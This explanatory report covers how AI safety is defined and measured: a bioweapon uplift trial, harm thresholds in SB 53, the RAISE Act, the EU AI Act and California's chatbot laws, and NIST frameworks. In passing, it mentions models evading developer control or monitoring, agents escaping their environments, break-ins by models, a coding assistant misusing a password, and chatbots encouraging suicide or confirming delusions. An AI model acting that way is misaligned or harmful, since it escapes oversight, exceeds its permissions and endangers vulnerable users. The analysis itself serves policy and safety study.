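The records show some of what went wrong. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps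 because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

### What the trial says about newer models

Hong and colleagues' result does not rule out that mid-2025 models gave dangerous help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had much less power than intended. They calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The interval also includes ratios that a cautious regulator would reject, since it extends well above a limit of 1.5 like the one in the Heron example.

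The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, because GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. AISI's hacking tests went from a weakly defended network to a much harder one in about eight months. The help that models give in a laboratory may not have improved at the same speed, but it would be unsafe to assume that it hasn't improved. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

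Some of the obstacles in the trial are more likely to last than others. Wrong DNA sequences are mistakes in the model's output, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised in biology make fewer of them. Users may also get better at asking models for help. Sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye depend on practice, so better text answers may not help as much with those. A repeat of the trial with current models could plausibly show a large benefit or another small one.

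The warning about indirect evidence does carry over. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 were among the models in both the computer-based study and the laboratory trial. The computer-based study found that novices were about four times as accurate with AI, while the laboratory trial estimated a ratio of 1.4. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the tasks and measures differed, but a developer that had only the computer-based result would probably overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory.

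### Official guidance and unsettled questions

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is an initial public draft of guidance on uplift studies, numbered SP 2400-801. CAISSI published it on 24 November. It is open for comment until 22 February and may still change. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for all AI, so the guidance is not limited to machines smarter than people.

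Researchers have not settled how to design these studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) discusses several difficulties. There is no objective way to calculate the best size for a study, although a larger one is more likely to reveal how people actually use AI. A varied group of participants is more realistic but requires many more people. Most studies will probably recruit university students, who tend to be motivated and to know how to use AI already. Someone also has to watch the participants throughout, to collect data and to keep them safe.

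Studies of individuals may underestimate what a group could do. Hong and colleagues had people work alone, but an organisation planning an attack could divide the tasks, so the person who is good with AI would not also need to be good at manual lab work. In other respects, the trial was easier than real life, because participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. The trial cannot show which of these opposing effects is larger.

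### From a measurement to a verdict

Somebody has to set a threshold before an uplift of 10 points can be called safe or unsafe, and they also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. The rule could be that a model passes unless the evidence shows that it exceeds the threshold, or that it fails unless the evidence rules that out. The filtered version of Heron, with a ratio of 1.1 and an interval up to 2.6, passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

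The second rule is very demanding when few people succeed. In Hong and colleagues' core tasks, the success rate in the comparison group was 6.6%. To show that the ratio for these tasks was below 1.5, a regulator would need more than 600 people in each group, even if AI made no difference. A laboratory trial that large is hardly practical for every new model, so developers will usually have to rely on cheaper evidence.

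Small uplifts can matter a great deal at the weapons level. The expected extra harm is the number of people who try, multiplied by the uplift, multiplied by the harm from each success. If 200 people a year tried to cause an epidemic, AI raised their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and each success killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 200 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 2,000 extra deaths a year. No trial with a few hundred participants could detect an uplift that small.

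Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with non-novel weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement in his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

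The two thresholds require different evidence. For a known weapon, the main worry is that AI could let many more people do what specialists can already do, so a trial with novices is relevant. A new weapon would require invention, and the people most able to use AI for that are probably experts. Hong and colleagues' trial of novices is therefore almost irrelevant to the higher threshold. It also does not contradict Anthropic's decision about the lower one, because it used much older models and could not rule out substantial uplift even from those.

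Whether a model exceeds a limit also depends on where the company sets it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a controlled trial with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A limit of 1.5 would stop both models, a limit of 2 would stop only Opus 4, and a limit of 3 would stop neither, but the trial cannot show which limit is right.

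### Which definition covers uplift

Uplift research belongs to AI safety under both the broad and the narrow definitions. Researchers can already measure uplift on existing models, but the harm they fear most could kill thousands or millions of people. The work fits the catastrophic definition because of those stakes, and it fits the harm-reduction definition because it aims to reduce harm. It also fits the engineers' procedure, since uplift is one of the numbers needed to estimate a risk.

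The weapons level fits the catastrophic definition better than the cyber level does. Someone who can use AI to break into a company's network might steal customer records or shut down a power station, and a test like Zero Energy measures the skill but not how it would be used. A person who counts only preventing catastrophes as safety would have to call the same test safety research if the worry is a power station shutdown, and crime prevention if the worry is stolen records.

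The definitions would lead to different thresholds, though. A regulator concerned only with mass deaths could accept a model that doubled the number of successful break-ins at small businesses, as long as it gave no meaningful help with attacks on hospitals or the power supply. A regulator using the harm-reduction definition would have to count the break-ins too and set a limit for them.

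## Definitions in laws and company policies

Legislators have already chosen thresholds for harm from AI, mostly without defining "AI safety". Each of the four laws compared here defines a narrower term and attaches duties to it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the starting date for California's SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, came into force on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027.

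| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | SB 243 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk | Companion chatbot |
| Harms | Death, serious injury, loss of property | The same | Harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Suicide and self-harm; for minors, also sexual content |
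| Severity threshold | More than 50 people or over $1 billion, in a single incident | The same | A "significant impact" on the EU market, with no number | None |
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations | Anyone offering a companion chatbot to users in California |
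| What it triggers | A published framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports | A published protocol for suicidal users, and yearly reports from July 2027 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025 | In force, with amendments signed in September 2026 |

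### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both size and route. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

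- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These routes resemble the weapons, cyber and control levels, but the cyber route is much narrower. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on several hospitals, the definition would not cover the attack, no matter how many patients died, because the gang would be overseeing it. An attack that someone started and left running would probably be covered. SB 53 therefore covers uplift for people building weapons, but very little of the uplift AI gives human hackers.

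The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion just because a rival's free chatbot gives the same instructions. Otherwise, developers could excuse each release by arguing that it makes harm only slightly easier than the last one did.

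Every developer of a model above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies, but smaller developers face no fine for failing to publish or report.

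An event can be a critical safety incident with far fewer than 50 victims. A loss of control counts if it injures one person. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 probably did not qualify, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

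Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. In New York, a repeat violation can cost $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will oversee the law. The act does not give victims a right to sue.

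### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model to the many products built on it. *Recital 110* gives examples ranging from major accidents to the spread of discriminatory content.

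*Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The EU could therefore include a powerful model trained with too little computation to fall under California's law.

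A developer cannot tell from a definition this broad what to test. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed instructions to companies that choose to sign it. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Hoffmann's study, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also consider wider risks, including harm to fundamental rights and societal well-being, and identify which of these their model poses, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

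The code thus resembles the catastrophic definition in the risks companies must always assess, and the harm-reduction definition in the others they should consider. A signatory must assess weapons risk, but it can examine discrimination and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

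The Act sets a far lower threshold for a "serious incident". A single death counts if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. So does serious damage to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories of the code must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

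### Companion chatbots in California

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers one type of product. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and some video-game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT probably qualifies, since it can remember users and hold personal conversations, and people do not use it only for work. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* stresses that the definition is narrow, and a homework helper that forgot every conversation might not qualify.

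The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. This duty has no minimum number of victims and no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it applies equally to a two-person start-up and OpenAI. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

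In September 2026 Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, which OpenAI supported and which is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists "covered harms" to children: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. From July 2027, operators must assess these risks before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Unless a parent changes the settings, children will be limited to chatting for one hour at a time and two hours a day.

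Under California's chatbot law, if a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher (2026) suggested in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, where he reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator must try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

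SB 1119 comes close to the harm-reduction definition, but only for people under 18. Neither chatbot law provides a comparable assessment of psychological harm, privacy or discrimination for adults in California.

### Sixty deaths in a year

In a hypothetical case, over the course of one year, sixty people die by suicide after talking to the same chatbot, which runs on its developer's own frontier model. The victims did not know each other, and their conversations were unconnected. Investigators conclude that the chatbot's replies contributed to every death.

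Sixty deaths exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law requires the deaths to arise from a single incident. On an ordinary reading, sixty unconnected conversations are sixty incidents with one death each, so they don't meet the threshold. Lawyers could argue that the release of one faulty update was the incident and that all sixty deaths resulted from it. This argument has some chance of succeeding because the law does not define "incident".

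The bill's history weakens the argument that it covers harm accumulated over time. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year of running a dangerous chatbot could easily be a course of conduct. By the time a California State Assembly committee analysed the amended bill, legislators had lowered the number to 50 and kept only "single incident".

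The deaths also did not happen in a way that SB 53 covers. The chatbot did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but it is normally a separate crime from murder, and SB 53 does not list it. The law would probably not apply even if all sixty people had died after one group conversation, which would be a single incident.

The result would be the same under New York's law once it takes effect. Under this wording, 51 deaths at once from a poison designed with expert-level help from AI would count as a catastrophe, but 6,000 separate suicides would not.

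A reasonable argument for the restriction is that if legislators added up every death in a year, almost any very popular product could count as catastrophic. For example, a fault that killed one in ten million of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would kill 80. A law about sudden disasters would then also cover ordinary product safety, which the Office of Emergency Services is not an obvious body to handle. But this is an argument for dividing the work between laws, so it holds only if another law covers the sixty deaths.

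In California, that law is SB 243, assuming the chatbot meets its definition. The deaths alone would not prove a violation, because the law requires the company to maintain a protocol, and a company could maintain one that failed sixty times. A family would have to show that the protocol was missing or inadequate under the law, and that this caused the injury. Unlike the Heron example, the law sets no maximum rate of dangerous replies. The yearly reports that begin in July 2027 must include the number of referrals to crisis services but need not include the number of deaths or dangerous replies, so the official figures could omit all sixty deaths.

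If the victims were children and the deaths occurred after July 2027, SB 1119 would give prosecutors more grounds for a case, because it requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Penalties go up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so one violation affecting all sixty would cost at most $300,000 if negligent or $900,000 if intentional. Parents could also sue for damages. Families of adults would depend on SB 243 and on the general law of negligence and product liability, as many of the families now suing OpenAI do.

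In the EU, each death could be a serious incident on its own, so the developer would not need to connect the sixty cases before reporting them. It is less certain that the deaths also reveal a systemic risk. They affect public health, and one fault in a model could spread to many products. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could object that much weaker chatbots also give dangerous replies to suicidal people. The four compulsory risks in the code do not settle the question. One of them, harmful manipulation, might describe a chatbot that deepened a user's despair to prolong the conversation, but not one that merely missed a warning sign.

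All of these laws would work badly if nobody noticed the deaths. When a user dies, the company usually sees only that they have stopped writing. Sixty families in different places might each believe their case was unique, whereas an explosion that killed sixty people would be on the news within minutes.

### How a framework turns a definition into a trigger

A company cannot decide when to delay a release from a definition of catastrophe alone, because the harm a model causes cannot be measured before it is released. Frontier safety frameworks therefore use something testers can measure in advance, usually a capability. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but requires large developers to describe the thresholds they themselves set for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

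Samwald and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail. A signatory names the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm. It then sets tiers of risk, explains when a risk is acceptable, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. During development, it runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It fully assesses the model before putting it on the market, and if the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Anthropic, for example, used a tier when it decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

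Capability thresholds suit weapons better than self-harm. A model that knows more biology can generally give more help with a pathogen, so a threshold gives some warning. But a model does not need to be very capable to give a terrible answer to someone in crisis, and one of the most capable models scored highest in Vowels and colleagues' tests of such conversations. A threshold that takes effect only when a model becomes more capable could miss a danger that was greatest in older, weaker models. For self-harm, a framework would need to set a maximum rate of bad replies instead.

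Most frameworks and laws focus on the same few dangers. California's legislators named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the findings at the start of SB 53. Anthropic's framework covers the same three, along with automated AI research. *Safety and Security Framework* (August 2025) includes cyber offence and the four kinds of weapon among its "key systemic risks" because their effects may cascade, fall unevenly or be hard to contain.

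Companies and legislators have influenced each other, so their agreement on which dangers to name is weaker evidence than it looks that these are the right ones. According to the same findings in SB 53, the major developers had already adopted frontier frameworks voluntarily before the law made them compulsory. European companies and regulators likewise worked from a shared code.

NVIDIA and Cohere are reportedly exceptions. NVIDIA's framework is said to include discrimination at scale, and Cohere's to include harm from ordinary use as well as misuse. The method allows companies to include such harms. A company could set a limit on the difference in error rates between groups of job applicants, and could probably measure that difference more accurately than it can measure help with a pathogen.

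### Two definitions in one company

OpenAI uses a narrow definition of harm for some decisions and a broad one for others. It makes release decisions using its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which covers severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibited people from using its products for harassment or to promote suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and set no minimum amount of harm.

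OpenAI's content tests also follow the broad definition. In October 2025 the company announced that its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and other mental-health emergencies. A reply that encourages one person to attempt suicide therefore fails these safety tests, although it is far below the framework's threshold for severe harm.

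A company can hold both definitions without contradicting itself. It might sensibly refuse to release a model that could help kill thousands of people, while using training and filters to reduce less severe harms in models it has released. But the two definitions have different consequences. The company's own policy obliges it to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, but it can wait until it sees a content test score to decide whether the score is bad enough to delay the model.

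This difference has legal consequences under SB 53. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own catastrophic-risk framework, but ignoring a poor result in a self-harm test doesn't violate the law unless the framework includes that test. The law thus gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks short, because the Attorney General can enforce every promise they add.

### What falls between the laws

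Separate laws can cover much of AI safety without a shared definition. The sixty deaths fall outside SB 53, but SB 243 at least applies to the chatbot, whether or not suicide prevention counts as part of AI safety. A single threshold for both laws would probably be worse. A threshold of 50 deaths would exclude individual suicides, and a threshold of one would require a company to treat every serious product fault as a catastrophe.

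Separate laws can leave gaps that nobody is responsible for. For example, a chatbot might confirm an adult user's delusion that a relative is plotting against him until he attacks her, which resembles what the Soelberg estate alleges. SB 53 would not apply, because there are too few victims and the harm did not occur by any of the three routes. SB 243 requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm, but not for delusions or violence towards others. SB 1119 requires measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging violence, but only when the user is a child. The victim's family could still sue for negligence or over a defective product, but none of the three laws would have made the company test for this danger before anyone was hurt.

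Cyberattacks that people direct themselves are crimes, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act also don't require a developer to assess how much its model helps the attackers. A developer may make this assessment voluntarily, or because it has signed the European code, which lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess.

Other gaps come from timing. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors (CalMatters, 2026). These include reminding them every three hours to take a break and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The deletion has no specified starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new Californian laws. Most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July, so for six months children in California will apparently have fewer specific protections than they have now, although the suicide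 protocol will still apply to everyone.

The EU has postponed protections against AI discrimination for longer. Its AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that many of these rules, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A welfare office could therefore use an unfair algorithm for several more years before the Act's requirements apply, although existing equality law would still cover its decisions.

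Legislators would have to look for gaps like these deliberately. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 2027. The department can recommend changes to who has duties under the law, but it does not have to consider whether "catastrophic risk" covers the right harms. New York's new office will be able to recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its yearly reports, which start in 2028.

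## What NIST has defined and how it works

The laws of California, New York and the EU set thresholds for harm from AI but leave most measurement questions to developers and technical bodies. The main technical body in the United States is NIST, a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST has defined what makes an AI system safe and, since October 2026, what counts as an incident in which an AI agent escapes its operator's control. None of its main AI publications defines AI safety as a field.

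### From mandate to publication

NIST wrote its two best-known AI texts on orders from Congress and the president. Congress asked for the AI Risk Management Framework in a 2020 law on AI research. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency began with a public request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It published version 1.0 in January 2023 and expects to review it with formal outside input by 2028.

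President Biden's 2023 executive order asked for a companion text on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. That companion is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called AI 600-1, which NIST's Editorial Review Board approved on 25 July 2024. A public working group identified the risks, as NIST acknowledged in the public draft, but the group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. The actions that AI 600-1 recommends mostly concern those four subjects, so the decision to focus on them shaped the final guidance.

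NIST can spend years revising its definitions. Its vocabulary of attacks on AI systems began as a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which was open for comment until January 2020. It was still a draft in March 2023, when a new draft by Oprea and Vassilev (2023), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, replaced it and NIST asked for comments again. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published an updated edition, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor on 9 November 2026. The latest draft concentrates on AI agents, which were not a practical concern when the work began.

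### How a voluntary text gains force

NIST's AI guidelines are voluntary, but others can make them binding, most simply through a contract. If a hospital's contract for a chatbot requires the supplier to follow AI 600-1, a supplier that ignores it has broken the contract. The federal government can do the same on a much larger scale. NIST lists an agreement between its AI centre and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. A company can refuse a voluntary test, but refusing is harder when a sale depends on the result.

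Legislators can also put a definition into a statute, or refer to a guideline by name. For example, a NIST guide to computer security and a federal statute share a definition of an incident, according to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A company using the guide's definition is therefore also using the law's, though the shared wording doesn't show which text came first.

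Auditors could also check whether companies follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has matched the framework, clause by clause, with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, so a company can use much of the same paperwork for both. But NIST's clauses refer to "the organization's risk tolerance", so an auditor would mainly check that the company had chosen a tolerance and kept to it, however much risk it allowed.

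In court, a voluntary text can be evidence of what a careful company would have done. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for prosecutors on how to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular testing method. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a risk-based programme, even one that failed to prevent misconduct. A company could offer its use of NIST's framework as evidence of such a programme. The families suing OpenAI could argue that the company ignored a danger NIST had publicly described, though a judge would not have to accept either argument.

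### "Safe" as one characteristic of seven

The AI Risk Management Framework lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others are validity and reliability, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST took its wording for "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, published in 2022. Under defined conditions, a safe system must not create a state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered".

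Unlike Guide 51, this wording does not mention tolerable risk. Read literally, every car would count as unsafe under it, since driving endangers life even when the car works perfectly. NIST avoids this by putting the definition inside a procedure for managing risk, and by acknowledging that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive.

By this definition the sepsis model was unsafe, because its bad alerts endangered patients. It was also neither valid nor reliable. A hiring tool that ranked women below men would fail on fairness but would normally count as safe. Counting it as safe does less damage than it would under a law that covered only safety, because a company that follows the framework has to consider all seven characteristics. It can still affect which risks the company addresses first, since NIST gives the most urgent priority to safety risks that could cause serious injury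 or death.

The phrase "defined conditions" is a weakness when the system is a chatbot. A developer might define the conditions as ordinary conversation with healthy adults, then call the chatbot safe even though it gives terrible answers to people in crisis. NIST partly addresses this problem under reliability, by asking for systems that minimise potential harm to people even in unexpected settings.

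NIST also states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry rule applies, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The framework's one rule for stopping applies when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. The developer should then safely halt development and deployment until it can manage the risk. NIST sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic" or "severe", so a company that thought its model fell short of both could carry on and still say it was following the framework.

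### Twelve risks of generative AI

AI 600-1 lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. false statements that a model presents with confidence
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. loss of privacy
5. environmental damage
6. harmful bias, and outputs that are too much alike
7. poor relationships between people and AI, such as over-reliance
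8. misinformation and disinformation
9. hacking with AI, and attacks on AI systems
10. infringement of intellectual property
11. obscene and abusive images
12. components from suppliers that nobody has checked properly.

The table applies both texts to three of the dangers that a definition in levels separates.

| | "Safe" in the AI Risk Management Framework | Risk in AI 600-1 | Left to the developer |
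|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm replies | Covered, because a bad reply can endanger the user's life | Risk 3, which includes "recommendations to carry out self-harm" | How many dangerous replies are too many |
| Cyber uplift | Covered if an attack endangers health or property; theft of data fits less well | Risk 9, which includes "lowered barriers for offensive cyber capabilities" | Which tools to compare the model with, and how much uplift to allow |
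| Weapons uplift | Covered, if the "defined conditions" include deliberate misuse | Risk 1, which includes easier access to dangerous information | The same two choices, with far more at stake |

On self-harm, NIST goes slightly further than the list. It notes that people disclose mental-health problems to chatbots and, when in distress, react badly to unhelpful responses, implying that a chatbot can fail someone by withholding help as well as by giving the wrong kind. Under risk 7, AI 600-1 also warns of "emotional entanglement" between people and AI systems. A developer who read the document in 2024 would have known to look for most of the failures alleged by the families now suing OpenAI, but it sets no minimum standard for a chatbot's replies.

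The evidence NIST gave for its list of risks is more dated than the list itself. In 2024 the agency cited research in which language models offered "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning biological attacks. Anthropic has since treated one of its models as having reached the company's threshold for help with non-novel weapons. NIST also wrote that models could find "some vulnerabilities" in software, and two OpenAI models have since broken through AISI's hardest simulated network. NIST's reasoning about harm is still sound. It notes in a footnote that the idea of harm presumes a baseline that the harmful factor makes worse, and uplift studies depend on the same idea.

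AI 600-1 deliberately leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Loss of control is not among its twelve risks, so the list would not have led a developer to test whether an agent might break out of its environment. It covers present harms almost as broadly as the harm-reduction definition does, but omits a danger that people who hold the catastrophic definition often put first.

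NIST also labels each risk with the characteristics of trustworthy AI that it threatens. At least nine of the twelve risks have the label "safe", meaning that they threaten safety. These include misinformation and environmental damage, such as a model's carbon emissions, but not harmful bias, such as discrimination against a group of people. This classification fits neither the catastrophic definition of AI safety nor the harm-reduction definition.

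### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST's centre for testing advanced AI has had three names in three years.

| Name | Since | Official purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | To build the science for "safe, secure, and trustworthy development and use of AI" |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | To be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" |
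| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | The same, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems" |

While the centre still had "safety" in its name, a federal advisory committee, NAIAC, urged it to interpret the word broadly. The committee's members came from technology companies, universities, a trade union body and civil society. In its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), the committee wrote that "AI safety is expansive" and includes weak and powerful systems, near and distant dangers, and bias as well as weapons. It also worried that testers were leaving things out, citing a finding that 86% of generative AI evaluations looked at what a system could do, not at how people interacted with it or how it affected society. The committee's description of AI safety was close to an official American definition, but it was advice to NIST rather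 than a NIST text.

The next administration reversed the institute's direction. In March 2025 NIST reportedly told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from their objectives, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute. Purdue University's page on its partner NIST, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, includes the new mission sentence, which refers to "securing" systems instead of making them safe.

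In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST posted a notice about this instruction on its website, but in August 2026 the site still displayed version 1.0 of the framework.

The centre's priorities continued to shift towards trade and security. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its five areas of focus: AI adoption across the American economy, international conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The centre also kept testing models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements in mid-2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had renegotiated its earlier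 agreements to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the language of the executive branch. NIST's *Super intelligence* says the agency is updating its communications to comply. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks to concentrate on. It refers repeatedly to security, but not to safety or self-harm.

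The new term covers the same machines as the old one. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order borrows an existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Under this definition, the sepsis model counts as a super intelligence. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now but complicated terminology for companies' governance programmes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

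Changing a label matters more for a standards body than for most agencies because shared terms are much of what it produces. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities. California has ordered its own agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on the websites of federal departments. A foreign engineer who reads about an "SI control incident" might imagine the escape of a superhuman machine, when it could be a coding assistant using a password it shouldn't have.

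### Control incidents and attacks on AI

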